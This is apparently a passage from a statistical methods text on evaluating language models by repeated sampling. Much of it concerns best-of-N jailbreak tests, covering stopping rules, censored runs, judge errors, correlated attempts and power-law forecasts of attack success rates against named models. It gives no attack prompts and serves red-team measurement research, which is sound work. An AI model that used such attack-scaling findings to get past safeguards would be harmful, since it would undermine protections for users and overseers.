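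An evaluator who wants a simple average can use the two-stage design in *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026). The first stage makes the same small number of attempts at every problem, and its results determine how to allocate the rest. For each problem, the final estimate is

w·(first-stage rate) + (1 − w)·(second-stage rate),

with w fixed before the evaluation starts. This is unbiased as long as every problem gets at least one attempt in the second stage. Simply dividing all successes by all attempts is not, because the first stage's share of the attempts then depends on its own results. The same approach works for pass@k, but a stage can contribute an unbiased estimate only if it has at least k attempts at each problem. At large k, that usually means using the first stage only to plan the second.

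Selection bias can look like a benefit of adaptive allocation when the same samples both guide the allocation and measure its success. *Sampling Luck Masquerades as Allocation Gain* (2026) shows this effect in solvers for optimization problems. The study found no detectable gain over equal allocation at its level of precision. Using fresh attempts for the final comparison avoids this bias.

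## What is different about best-of-N jailbreak evaluations?

An attacker needs only one harmful reply, so a best-of-N test usually stops retrying a request once it gets one. Hughes and colleagues did this, and Schaeffer and colleagues report that those attempts ran in batches of 60.

Kazdan and colleagues give a count of 10,000 attempts per request, which conflicts with this rule for any request that succeeded early. Under the rule, a request that first succeeded at attempt 12 has 12 recorded attempts, or 60 if the records include the rest of the batch.

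Here, a run is the series of attempts at one request, T is the number of the first successful attempt, and N is the maximum number of attempts.

### What stopping at the first success does

A run that stops at T has one success in T attempts, so its observed rate is 1/T. As noted earlier, this is too high on average. Without a cap, the probability that T = t is p(1 − p)^(t−1), and the mean of 1/T is

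Σ p(1 − p)^(t−1)/t = −p·ln(p)/(1 − p).

For p = 0.01 this is 0.047, nearly five times the true rate.

The unbiased estimator of pass@k has the same problem because it assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of attempts in advance. With one success in T attempts, it equals min(1, k/T). The table shows its average when we treat the problems in the running example as requests and continue every run until its first success.

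| k | Hard request: true | Hard request: mean of min(1, k/T) | Benchmark: true | Benchmark: mean of min(1, k/T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.047 | 0.255 | 0.370 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.275 | 0.547 | 0.637 |
| 50 | 0.395 | 0.673 | 0.697 | 0.837 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.926 |
| 200 | 0.866 | 0.963 | 0.933 | 0.981 |

The relative bias is larger for harder requests. If p is far below 1/N, a success is about equally likely at any of the N attempts, so the formula overstates ASR@k by a factor of about 1 + ln(N/k). At k = 100 and N = 10,000, that factor is 5.6.

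The remedy is to use the share of requests with T ≤ k. This estimate is unbiased for every k up to a common cap, because a request breaks within k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k whether or not the run would have continued. No other unbiased estimate can be computed from the stopped runs. At k = 1, the estimate uses only the first attempt at each request, however long the run.

Sampling until the second success, instead of stopping at the first, recovers much of the lost information. If the second success comes on attempt T₂, then min(1, k/(T₂ − 1)) is an unbiased estimate of pass@k. If a run reaches the cap of N attempts before its second success, the ordinary formula applies with n = N. On a hard request, continuing to the second success lowers the standard error at k = 1 from 0.099 to 0.019, but it increases the average run from 100 attempts to 200.

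A single T gives little information about p. The exact 95% interval runs from 1 − 0.975^(1/T) to 1 − 0.025^(1/(T−1)), or 0.00025 to 0.037 for T = 100. Even so, the order of the requests by difficulty is fairly stable. When Hughes and colleagues repeated the test on GPT-4o-mini with different random seeds, the rank correlations between runs were 0.78 and 0.86. The requests must therefore differ in difficulty by much more than this noise.

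### Do the published curves have this bias?

The attack success rate (ASR) at the cap is the fraction of requests that were jailbroken. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the 78% at 10,000 attempts is 124 of 159 requests. The values at smaller k need more care. Hughes and colleagues computed them by drawing attempts without replacement from each request's recorded run until they drew a success, then averaging over 100 such resamples. If the run ends at its first success, resampling moves that success to a random position, so the request's expected success rate at k is min(1, k/T), where T is the number of attempts in the run.

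In that case, it is possible to undo the bias. If R(k) is the resampled curve, the share of requests that actually broke by attempt k is

R(k) − k·[R(k + 1) − R(k)].

This correction lowers the published success rate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 100 attempts from 41% to about 31%. It would also change the claim by Hughes and colleagues that 53% to 71% of the successful jailbreaks on Claude and GPT models needed only 100 attempts. These figures match the curve's value at 100 attempts divided by its value at 10,000. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the corrected figure would be 39% instead of 53%.

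But the published curve is also too steep near the cap for this explanation to fit well. Between 7,200 and 10,000 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR rises from 76.67% to 77.99%, which is 2.1 requests. Under min(1, k/T), each request first broken in this range adds at most 0.28 requests to the rise, so there must be at least eight of them. The power law that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted for this model predicts about three. The other five models in the same cost table show a similar mismatch. Perhaps some runs continued after a success, or the resampling worked differently from its description. The published percentages aren't enough to settle this, but the attempt-by-attempt records would be.

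The same check applies to the two later papers. Schaeffer and colleagues say they computed ASR@k with the unbiased estimator, which would give min(1, k/T) on stopped runs. They call the stopping rule a second-order correction that changes none of their main figures. That may be true overall, but a factor of 5.6 on the hardest requests is large. Kazdan and colleagues shuffle the attempts and treat the full set as the ground truth for their predictions. If their jailbreak data consist of stopped runs, that ground truth is too high at small k. Their mathematics and programming results avoid this problem because they use a fixed 10,000 attempts per problem.

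Hughes and colleagues' error bars show the standard deviation across the 100 resamples. At the cap, a resample without replacement contains the entire run, so all the resamples give the same result and the error bar has zero length. If the 159 requests are a sample from a larger population, the standard error of the 78% is √(0.78 × 0.22/159), or 3.3 percentage points.

### Runs that end without a success

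When a run reaches its cap of N attempts without a success, the evaluator knows only that T is greater than N. Statisticians call such an observation censored. If every request has the same cap, censoring causes no difficulty for k up to N, because a request still unbroken after N attempts was also unbroken after the first k.

Unequal caps do cause difficulty. A survival curve handles this by estimating the chance of a first success at each attempt from the requests still running. Let r_t be the number of requests that are unbroken and still running just before attempt t, and d_t the number that break at attempt t. The Kaplan–Meier estimate is

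ASR@k = 1 − Π (1 − d_t/r_t), for t from 1 to k.

In the earlier rate-limit example, where 20 hard requests had only 30 attempts each instead of 50, the true ASR@50 is 0.697. Counting the short, unbroken runs as unbroken at k = 50 gives about 0.671, and dropping them gives about 0.787. The survival curve gives about 0.697 because only hard requests remain unbroken after 30 attempts, so the runs that continue are representative of those that stopped there.

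If the rate limit had ended those 20 runs after one attempt, the survival curve would give about 0.75. At that stage, many easy requests are still unbroken, so the runs that continue are easier on average than those that ended. The method therefore requires that the requests that drop out at a given attempt are no harder or easier than the others still unbroken.

False alarms can also cause early censoring. Hughes and colleagues stopped a run when their judge flagged a reply, then reviewed the flagged replies by hand and reclassified the false positives. A run that ended on a false alarm at attempt 300 is evidence of only 300 failures, so counting it as unbroken at 10,000 makes the ASR too low. If a request has a true success rate of 0.001 per attempt and a false-alarm rate of 0.001, about half of its runs will end on a false alarm, so its recorded ASR cannot rise much above 50%. Hughes and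 colleagues attribute the plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 to this reclassification and suggest continuing such runs from where they stopped. Treating the runs as censored at the false alarm is a remedy that requires no further sampling, provided that false alarms are no more common on hard requests than on easy ones.

The survival curve has no data beyond the largest cap. Hughes and colleagues' standard resampling assumes that unbroken requests have a success rate of zero. In a modified version, they assigned each unbroken request a random rate between the lowest observed one and a value about 30 times smaller. This improved their forecasts for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on text. On images, it made the forecasts too high by 32% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini Pro. The modified version also gives each broken request a rate of 1/T, which is too high on average.

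### Binomial or negative binomial?

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest correcting for the stopping rule by replacing the beta-binomial distribution with a beta-negative-binomial one and adjusting for the cap. The negative binomial distribution describes how many failures occur before a set number of successes, which fits runs that stop at a success. But Kazdan and colleagues' earlier argument that a rule based only on past outcomes leaves the best fit unchanged applies equally to stopping at a success.

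These positions are compatible. For a run that breaks at attempt T, the two likelihoods are

- binomial, with one success in T attempts: T·p(1 − p)^(T−1)
- negative binomial, with T − 1 failures before the first success: p(1 − p)^(T−1).

The binomial and negative binomial likelihoods differ only by the factor T, which doesn't involve p. Averaging over a beta distribution of success rates with parameters α and β leaves that factor unchanged, so the same α and β maximize both. This still holds when attempts are capped at N, because a run with no success contributes (1 − p)^N to both likelihoods, as long as the negative binomial version uses the probability of no success in N attempts. The beta-binomial likelihood therefore already includes the adjustment that Schaeffer and colleagues call for.

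This equivalence requires the actual number of attempts in each run. Recording a request that broke at attempt 12 as 1 success in 10,000 makes it look almost unbreakable. The equivalence also doesn't hold for methods that fit a distribution to the observed rates, such as the binned fit of Schaeffer and colleagues. These methods need a correction because stopped runs give rates of the form 1/T.

For a single request that first succeeds on attempt T, the likelihoods for a fixed number of attempts and for stopping at the first success both peak at p = 1/T. This estimate is still biased when runs stop at the first success, averaging 0.047 when the true rate is 0.01. The stopping rule also matters for any calculation that depends on results the evaluator could have seen but didn't, such as a confidence interval. With one success in 100 attempts, the exact 95% interval for p extends up to 0.054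 if the number of attempts was fixed, and up to 0.037 if the run stopped at its first success. Simulated data sets for a bootstrap or a test of fit should follow the same stopping rule as the real one.

Kazdan and colleagues prove that their predictions converge as the budget grows, but the proof does not apply to jailbreak runs that stop at the first success. It relies on the number of attempts at every problem growing without limit, whereas these runs never yield more than one success per request. Once the cap on attempts is high enough to break every breakable request, raising it further adds no information. Estimating α and β more precisely then requires testing more requests or continuing past the first success.

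### What batches change

With batches of 60, the evaluator sends 60 attempts at once and checks for a success afterwards. The right analysis depends on what the log contains:

| What the log contains for a broken request | Likelihood |
|---|---|
| Every outcome, including the rest of the last batch | p^c·(1 − p)^(n−c), with c successes in n attempts |
| The position of the first success only | p(1 − p)^(T−1) |
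| The number b of the batch that first succeeded | (1 − p)^(60(b−1))·[1 − (1 − p)^60] |

With a complete log, the last batch can contain several successes, so a negative binomial likelihood that assumes sampling stops at the first success no longer applies. The beta-binomial fit needs no change. A complete log also reduces the bias of the observed rate, c/n. For p = 0.01, c/n averages 0.0145, compared with 0.047 for runs that stop at exactly the first success. The improvement is smaller when successes are rare. At p = 0.0001, c/n still averages about five times the true rate, compared with nine times for runs that stop at the first success.

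The worst way to record the results is to count all 60 attempts in the last batch but only one success. On an easy request with p = 0.5, the first batch contains about 30 successes, but this record would give a rate of 1/60, or 0.017.

Sending attempts in batches of 60 doesn't affect the share of requests broken by attempt k when k is a multiple of 60. For other values of k, the evaluator needs to order the attempts within a batch, and should use the order in which they were sent. Harmful replies may take longer to generate than refusals, so ordering attempts by when they finish could place successes too late in the batch.

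### Errors in the judge

In the earlier example, a false-positive rate of 0.1% alone produced an ASR of 63% at N = 1,000. Missed successes distort the ASR less. If the judge detects a share s of the real successes, the recorded rate is s·p, and reaching the same ASR takes about 1/s times as many attempts. At s = 0.8, that is 25% more attempts, which hardly matters when N is large.

If f is the false-positive rate, the probability that the judge flags an attempt is

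r = s·p + f·(1 − p).

Solving for p gives a correction for requests with a fixed number of attempts:

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

The evaluator has to estimate f and s from replies that people have labeled, so the correction adds its own error:

Var(p) ≈ [Var(r) + (1 − p)²·Var(f) + p²·Var(s)]/(s − f)².

Suppose the judge flags 20 of 10,000 attempts at a request. In a separate check, it wrongly flagged 2 of 2,000 harmless replies and caught 90 of 100 harmful ones. The corrected success rate is 0.0011, with a standard error of 0.0009. Unlimited attempts at this request would lower the standard error only to 0.0008, because most of it comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, f. The exact 95% interval for f extends to 0.0036, which is above the observed flag rate of 0.002, so false alarms alone could explain all 20 flags.

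Stopped runs have no usable r for each request, but there is a correction for the whole curve if every request has the same f. A request stays unflagged for k attempts only if it produces neither a detected success nor a false alarm, so

corrected ASR@k = 1 − (1 − recorded ASR@k)/(1 − f)^k.

For a recorded ASR of 80% at k = 1,000 and f = 0.0005, the corrected value is 67%. If f is estimated from 5 false alarms in 10,000 harmless replies, uncertainty in f contributes a standard error of about 7 percentage points. Sampling error from 159 requests contributes about 5, and together they give a standard error of about 9. The correction does not account for missed successes, so the result corresponds to the true ASR after roughly s·k attempts.

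Assuming equal false-positive rates across requests is a strong assumption. If one request in ten has a false-positive rate of 1% and the rest have none, the average is still 0.1%. A model that always refuses would then have a recorded ASR of 10% at 1,000 attempts instead of 63%, and correcting with the average rate would give a negative ASR. False positives seem to follow patterns. Hughes and colleagues found that their judge often flagged replies that restated the request, gave too little detail or tried to work out what the altered text meant. They added filters for these patterns, such as a minimum length of 50 words. These lower f but may also reject some real successes.

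Measuring a very low false-positive rate requires many labeled replies. To keep false alarms from adding more than 5 percentage points at N = 1,000 for a model that always refuses, the false-positive rate f must be below about 0.00005. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 58,000 harmless replies without a false alarm. At N = 10,000, it takes almost 600,000. Reviewing flagged replies by hand, as Hughes and colleagues did, takes much less work when runs stop at the first flag, because each request then has at most one flagged reply. This review removes most false positives but can't find successes the judge missed.

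Judges disagree in part because they define harmful differently. Feng and colleagues report ASRs of 97.6% and 88.0% for the same attack on the same model under two judges. On 159 requests, the gap is about 15 requests, which is too large to be sampling error and wouldn't shrink with more attempts. Hughes and colleagues count a reply as a success if it contains relevant harmful information, even if incomplete. In their test of the defended model Cygnet, 90% of the replies that the judge flagged contained a notice that the defense had cut the reply off. They still counted these replies as successes because harmful information came before the notice. A judge that required complete answers could have produced a much lower ASR. Researchers should therefore report the judge and the definition of success with each ASR, and results from two defensible judges are more informative than a narrow error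 bar from one.

### When attempts are not independent

The formulas so far assume that attempts at a request are independent. Standard best-of-N sampling nearly satisfies this assumption, but reusing an altered prompt breaks it, because some versions of a request work much better than others. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded once and tried each 100 more times. At a sampling temperature of 1, text prompts succeeded again about 30% of the time on average. At temperature 0, most prompts either kept succeeding or kept failing.

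These retries give a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between the outcomes of two attempts with the same altered prompt. After one success, the probability that a second attempt succeeds is p + ρ(1 − p). With p = 0.01 and a retry success rate of 0.30, ρ is about 0.29. This estimate uses averages over many requests, so the true value for a given request could be quite different.

If an evaluator makes n attempts in groups of m, and attempts in the same group have correlation ρ, the observed rate is only as precise as one from

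n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent attempts. For 1,000 attempts, made up of 100 altered prompts tried ten times each, this effective sample size is about 275. If each prompt always gives the same result, it is 100.

Dependence also changes the ASR itself. On a request with p = 0.01, 100 attempts, each with a fresh alteration, have a 0.63 probability of at least one success. If ten alterations are tried ten times each, that probability is only about 0.10 when every prompt always gives the same result, and about 0.36 when ρ = 0.29 and success rates across prompts follow a beta distribution. An ASR at N = 100 is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator reports how many of the attempts used fresh alterations.

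Batches could create weaker correlations, for example if attempts sent together reach the same server or share a temporary fault. Schaeffer and colleagues note that batches complicate the samples' independence but do not estimate the correlation. Small correlations matter in large batches. With batches of 60 and a correlation of 0.01, 10,000 attempts give only as much information as about 6,300 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they give as much as about 1,450.

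When a run contains many batches and many successes, the evaluator can calculate the standard error without estimating ρ, by dividing the standard deviation of the batch success rates by the square root of the number of batches. This doesn't work for runs that stop at the first success, because all the successes are in one batch. Checking for dependence therefore requires running some requests for a fixed number of attempts. Spreading those attempts over several days would help reveal changes to the model or its filters during the test, which can affect every request at once.

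## How do measurement errors carry over into a fitted power law?

A power-law fit reduces a whole pass@k curve to two numbers. Taking logarithms of −log(pass@k) ≈ a·k^(−b) turns the curve into a straight line,

log(−log(pass@k)) = log a − b·log k,

so a regression can read b from the slope and log a from the height at k = 1. (All logarithms here are natural.) An error in pass@k moves a point up or down relative to this line, and errors in several points can tilt it.

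### From pass@k to the log-log scale

The delta method gives the size of these movements. If a smooth function g turns an estimate x into g(x), a small error in x gets multiplied by the slope of g, so the standard error of g(x) is about |g′(x)|·SE(x). Write q for the benchmark's pass@k. The slope of log(−log q) is 1/(q·log q), which gives

SE(log(−log q)) ≈ SE(q)/(q·|log q|).

Estimates for single problems lie between 0 and 1, so the population standard error of their average can't exceed about √(q(1 − q)/P). It reaches this bound when every estimate is exactly 0 or 1, as at k = n. For 159 problems, the number of requests in the best-of-N jailbreak tests, the bound gives:

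| q | Largest SE(q) | SE of log(−log q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.032 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.024 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.008 | 0.79 |

The standard error of pass@k is the same at 0.01 and 0.99, but on the log-log scale it is more than four times larger at 0.99. When pass@k (q) is close to 1, −log q is close to 1 − q, the share of problems still unsolved. At q = 0.99, that share is one or two problems out of 159, and an error bar of 1.96 standard errors extends by a factor of almost five in each direction. Points with q near 0.2 are the most precise on this scale.

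### Why ordinary least squares gives the wrong standard error

Ordinary least squares chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. It then estimates the standard error of the slope from the scatter around the line:

SE(b) = s/√(Σ(x − x̄)²),

where x is log k and s is the standard deviation of the residuals. This formula assumes that the points have independent errors of equal variance. Kazdan and colleagues object that pass@k estimates satisfy neither assumption.

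A fit that skips the second logarithm has the opposite imbalance to the one in the table above. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained their published values of a and b by minimizing squared errors in −log(pass@k) itself, whose standard error is SE(q)/q. With 159 problems this is up to 0.79 at q = 0.01 but only 0.008 at q = 0.99, so noise at small k affects their fit far more than noise at large k. Least-squares fits with and without the second logarithm can therefore give different exponents for the same data.

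The dependence is more serious. After c successes in n attempts at a problem, the unbiased estimates at successive k satisfy

pass@(k + 1) = pass@k + (1 − pass@k)·c/(n − k).

Repeating this step shows that any estimate below 1 determines all the others, which is Lemma 2 of Kazdan and colleagues. With 1 success in 50 attempts, for example, the estimates are 0.02 at k = 1, 0.20 at k = 10 and 0.50 at k = 25. All three are computed from the same count, so they are not independent data points.

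The lemma applies to each problem separately. A benchmark's average pass@1 doesn't determine its average pass@10, since benchmarks with different mixes of easy and hard problems can have the same pass@1. But every point on the average curve comes from the same P counts, so an unlucky draw of problems moves neighboring points together. The curve stays smooth and the residuals stay small, so the formula overstates the fit's precision.

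Adding more values of k makes the error worse. A grid of 100 values uses the same attempts and problems as a grid of ten, but the standard error formula divides by a sum that grows with every added point. A fine enough grid can therefore make the reported standard error arbitrarily small.

The spacing of the k values also affects the fit, because it determines how much weight each part of the curve gets. The usual regression includes every k, so with 100 attempts per problem, half the points lie above k = 50, a range that covers only 15% of the logarithmic axis.

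### A small simulated fit

A simulation small enough to check by hand shows how much measurement error can affect a fitted power law. An invented jailbreak test has 100 requests, and its true attack success rate is exactly ASR@k = exp(−3.4·k^(−0.3)). The first 200 decimals of π, split into successive pairs, give each request a random number from 00 to 99. A request counts as broken by attempt k if its number is below the true ASR@k, rounded to a whole percentage.

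| k | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True ASR (%) | 11 | 16 | 23 | 30 | 38 | 45 | 53 | 59 | 65 |
| Simulated ASR (%) | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 39 | 47 | 57 | 62 | 69 |

None of the nine simulated values is below the true one. This would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, but they are correlated because each request that breaks early also raises every later point.

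For the share of requests broken by attempts k and l, with k < l, the covariance is q_k(1 − q_l)/P. The delta method converts it to the log-log scale:

Cov(y_k, y_l) ≈ q_k(1 − q_l)/(P·q_k·log q_k·q_l·log q_l),

where y = log(−log q). In the simulated data, the correlation is 0.86 between the last two points and 0.25 between the first and the last. The fitted slope is a weighted sum of the heights y, so its variance follows from the full table of covariances:

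Var(b) = ΣΣ w_k·w_l·Cov(y_k, y_l), with w_k = (x_k − x̄)/Σ(x − x̄)².

The fits below use either all nine values of k or only the five that are powers of 4. The true b is 0.3.

| Fit | Errors assumed | b | SE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 5 values of k | Equal, independent | 0.319 | 0.008 | 0.292 to 0.345 |
| Ordinary, 9 values | Equal, independent | 0.319 | 0.006 | 0.305 to 0.333 |
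| Weighted, 9 values | Unequal, independent | 0.318 | 0.027 | 0.264 to 0.372 |
| Ordinary, 5 values | Full covariance | 0.319 | 0.035 | 0.249 to 0.388 |
| Ordinary, 9 values | Full covariance | 0.319 | 0.036 | 0.249 to 0.389 |
| Generalized, 9 values | Full covariance | 0.305 | 0.034 | 0.239 to 0.372 |

Going from five points to nine shrinks the naive interval by almost half, and the narrower interval excludes the true exponent. The corrected standard error hardly changes, and for the nine-point fit it is about six times the naive one. The points in this run happen to lie very close to a line, which makes the naive standard error smaller than usual. Over many such tests it would typically be about 0.013, still only about a third of the correct value.

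The same errors affect a. The nine-point ordinary fit gives a = 3.45, with a naive 95% interval of 3.2 to 3.7 and a corrected one of 2.5 to 4.7. The errors in log a and b have a correlation of about 0.73, because a steeper line through the middle of the data also starts higher. A paper that reports a and b with separate error bars should also report this correlation, because readers need it to work out the uncertainty of the curve.

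At k = 10,000, about ten times the largest k in the simulated data, the fitted line predicts an ASR of 83%. The naive interval is 82% to 84%, and the corrected one is 75% to 89%. The true value is 81%, which only the corrected interval contains. Even the corrected interval is reliable only if the power law continues to hold beyond the simulated data.

A similar calculation gives rough error bars for published exponents. Schaeffer and colleagues list b = 0.312 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet without an error bar. If we take the slope of the line between k = 10 and k = 10,000 on 159 requests, its standard error is nearly 0.03. The gap between this model and Gemini 1.5 Flash (0.303) could therefore easily be sampling error, but the gap between Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.256) and GPT-4o Mini (0.492) is too large for sampling error of this size to explain.

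### Choosing a remedy

Weighted least squares divides each squared residual by that point's variance, which stops the noisiest points from dominating the fit. But it still treats the points as independent, so its standard error keeps shrinking as the grid gets denser. With nine points in the simulation, its standard error is 0.027, which is too small because the full covariance gives about 0.036.

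Generalized least squares chooses the line that minimizes rᵀV⁻¹r, where r is the list of residuals and V is the full covariance matrix. If two neighboring points contain nearly the same information, it gives them together little more weight than one point. In the simulation, it improves precision only slightly because the variances are fairly similar between ASRs of 12% and 69%. It should help more when the curve extends close to 0 or 1.

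Its minimized sum can also be used to test the power law. If the law holds and V is right, the sum should average about the number of points minus two. In the simulation the sum is 2.7, below the expected 7, so there is no evidence of curvature. R², the usual measure of how well a line fits, is not a useful test here because correlated points lie close to a smooth curve whether or not a power law generated them.

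For ordinary pass@k data with n attempts per problem, the evaluator can estimate V from the per-problem estimates. The covariance between pass@k and pass@l is the sample covariance of their per-problem estimates divided by P, and the delta method converts it as before. A matrix estimated from P problems has rank at most P − 1, so it cannot be inverted with P or more values of k, and its inverse is unreliable even with far fewer. Five to ten widely spaced values of k are a sensible choice.

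To avoid the algebra, the evaluator can bootstrap whole problems, as for a benchmark average, and refit the line to each resample's pass@k curve. After about a thousand repetitions, the standard deviation of the fitted slopes estimates the standard error, and their 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles give a 95% interval. Each resample uses one set of problems for the whole curve, so it preserves the unequal variances and the correlations. In large samples, the bootstrap standard error approaches the full-covariance standard error for the same fit.

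The bootstrap over problems seems the best default. It works with any fitting method, including the one without the second logarithm, and shows how a and b vary together. Like the corrected intervals in the table, it estimates uncertainty for a population of problems. An evaluator interested only in these problems needs a covariance matrix built from within-problem noise instead.

### Biases that a wider interval doesn't fix

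An unbiased estimate of pass@k becomes biased after two logarithms, because log(−log q) is a curved function. Extending the delta method by one term gives the average error:

bias ≈ −½·(1 + log q)·SE²,

where SE is the standard error on the log-log scale. The bias is positive when q is below 1/e, or about 0.37, and negative above it. For 159 problems it can reach +0.05 at q = 0.01 and −0.03 at q = 0.9. Points at small k are thus too high on average and points at large k too low, and both errors make b too large. In the simulation this adds less than 0.005 to b, which is negligible beside a standard error of 0.036.

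The approximation fails when the ASR is near 0 or 1. If the true ASR is 0.99 and each of 159 requests either breaks or doesn't, all of them break about 20% of the time, and the evaluator would then have to take the logarithm of zero. Dropping the point in those cases reverses the bias, and the remaining values average about 0.09 too high. It is safer to decide in advance to fit only the range of k where several problems are solved and several are not. Maximum likelihood avoids taking logarithms of estimated rates because it fits the counts directly.

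A larger bias can come from fitting at values of k that are too small. Kazdan and colleagues give the general example

1 − pass@k = A/k^α + B/k^β,

where A is much larger than B but α is larger than β. The first term dominates at small k and fades faster, so the second determines the exponent at large k. Suppose A = 0.72, B = 0.08, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2. The failure rate falls from 0.80 at k = 1 to 0.165 at k = 10, which suggests an exponent of 0.69. Extending that line to k = 10,000 predicts a failure rate of 0.14%, but the true one is 1.3%. More problems would narrow the interval around 0.69 without moving it towards 0.2.

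A log-log plot of −log(pass@k) against k curves somewhat even when the failure rate f = 1 − pass@k is an exact power law in k. The curvature comes from the later terms in −log(1 − f) = f + f²/2 + f³/3 + …, which shrink faster than the first as k grows. The local slope is about 5% steeper than the true exponent at f = 0.1 and 64% steeper at f = 0.6. It therefore matters mainly at low pass rates whether a benchmark's power law holds for −log(pass@k) or for the failure rate. The exponent at large k depends on the left tail of the distribution of per-problem success rates, which small-k data measure poorly.

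A simple check is to refit after dropping the smallest values of k. If b changes by more than its error bar, the fitted range probably hasn't reached the final power law. A stable b is weaker evidence that it has, since a slower term may become visible only beyond the data.

Biased inputs also bias the fitted exponent. If the earlier correction for stopped jailbreak runs applies, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ASR at 100 attempts falls from 41% to 31%, while its ASR at 10,000 attempts stays at 78%. The slope between those two points then rises from 0.28 to 0.34, a change of about twice the rough standard error for this model's b.

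### How Hughes and colleagues fitted and forecast

Hughes and colleagues fitted log(−log(ASR)) against log N by linear regression. For each N, they used the average ASR over the 100 resamples described earlier, which they call trajectories. They spaced the values of N evenly on a logarithmic scale to avoid overweighting large N, where the points would otherwise be crowded, and they dropped the first five points. Dropping a fixed number of points gives some protection against curvature at small k, but it doesn't guarantee that the rest follow the final power law.

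To test forecasts, they fitted the line to data from 1,000 attempts per request and extended it to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. Here they fitted each of the 100 trajectories separately, then used the average of the predictions as the forecast and their standard deviation as its error bar. The forecasts differed from the observed ASR by an average of 4.4 percentage points for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio.

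The ASR itself rose much more, by an average of 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts for the six text models in the paper's cost table. The line therefore captures much of the increase. But its forecasts were consistently too low for models with a high final ASR, so its errors are not random. For GPT-4o, the ASR rose by 14 points and the forecast error was 5 points.

The error bars include the variation from drawing the recorded attempts in a different order and its effect on the fitted line. Fitting whole trajectories improves on the naive formula because each trajectory keeps the dependence between its points. But every trajectory uses the same 159 requests, so the error bars omit variation between problems. They also omit uncertainty in the recorded attempts, errors by the judge, and the possibility that the curve isn't a power law.

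If the trajectories are again drawn without replacement, they all have the same ASR at N = 1,000, and the forecasts differ only because the trajectories have different ASRs at smaller N. Resampling the requests as well, and fitting once per resample, would account for the missing between-problem error without changing the rest of the procedure.

The forecast test has a similar limit. Predicted and observed ASRs come from the same requests, so an unusually easy set raises both and hardly affects the difference between them. The average error of 4.4 points measures how well the line extrapolates for those requests. A forecast for new requests of the same kind would have a larger error.

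### Which regression did Kazdan and colleagues test?

Kazdan and colleagues report that regression predicts pass@k badly and often gives impossible rates above 1, which they clip to 1. They attribute the regression method to the papers behind both data sets. But the equation they print makes −log(pass@k) a linear function of log k, which is equivalent to

pass@k ≈ C·k^(−a),

with a negative a when pass@k rises. This is a power law in pass@k itself, and nothing stops it from passing 1. The form that Hughes and colleagues fitted is

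ASR@N = exp(−a·N^(−b)),

where a is the exponential of the fitted intercept and therefore always positive. Its predictions can't exceed 1, whatever the data. The regression that produced rates above 1 must have been a different one, and the printed equation fits the description.

When fitted to the nine simulated points, the printed equation passes 100% at about k = 1,900 and predicts an ASR of 170% at k = 10,000. The other form predicts 83% at k = 10,000, close to the true 81%.

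The statistical objections described above apply to both forms, and a benchmark may not follow a power law at all. The experiments show that the beta-binomial method is more accurate than a regression that can predict impossible rates, but they don't show how much more accurate it would be than the form Hughes and colleagues used.

Different sample sizes further complicate the comparison. Hughes and colleagues forecast from 1,000 attempts per request, or up to 159,000 in all, while the main comparison by Kazdan and colleagues allows 10,000 attempts for a whole benchmark. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that power-law fitting might be more viable with more samples.

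Schaeffer and colleagues found some separate evidence against the bounded form when they tested it on synthetic data with a known exponent, using subsets of the problems and attempts. The least-squares exponent had about ten times the relative error of an exponent derived from a fitted distribution of success rates. This supports the general criticism, but the test measured error in the exponent, not in predictions of pass@k. A fair test on real data would run the bounded regression and the beta-binomial fit on the same attempts, with the same budget and allocation.

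## Can the spread of problem difficulty be fitted instead, and how far can it forecast?

An evaluator can estimate how success rates are spread across problems, instead of fitting a curve to the benchmark average, and then calculate pass@k for any k from that distribution. This method fits the success counts directly, so it avoids regressing on correlated points. But it still has to estimate how many problems have success rates near zero, and the attempts provide little information about those problems.

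### Why the hardest problems set the exponent

The failure rate on a single problem, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially because each attempt multiplies it by 1 − p. A benchmark average that follows a power law therefore needs an explanation, and Schaeffer and colleagues explained it by the distribution of success rates across problems. They also plotted single problems from both data sets and reported the expected exponential decay. This is weak confirmation, because the unbiased estimator they used depends only on n and c, and for k well below n it gives roughly (1 − c/n)^k even if the attempts were not independent.

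Let F(k) be the average failure rate, 1 − pass@k, and let g(p) be the density of success rates across problems. Then

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k·g(p) dp.

For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is negligible unless p is at most a few times 1/k. Only the left tail of g matters. If g(p) ≈ C·p^(b−1) near zero, substituting u = kp gives

F(k) ≈ C·∫ p^(b−1)·e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. When F(k) is small, −log(pass@k) is nearly equal to it and follows the same power law.

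Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that if −log(pass@k) approaches A·k^(−b), the density near zero must approach (A/Γ(b))·p^(b−1). The proof assumes the density is well behaved near zero and no problem has a success rate of exactly 0.

Under such a density, the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^b. With b = 0.3, making x ten times smaller only halves that share, so there are always harder problems left to solve. Other distributions behave differently:

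| Success rates across problems | Failure rate F(k) at large k |
|---|---|
| All equal to p | Exponential, (1 − p)^k |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law with exponent 1 |
| Beta(α, β) | Power law with exponent α |
| Any distribution with a minimum above 0 | Exponential or faster |
| A share π at exactly 0 | Levels off at π |

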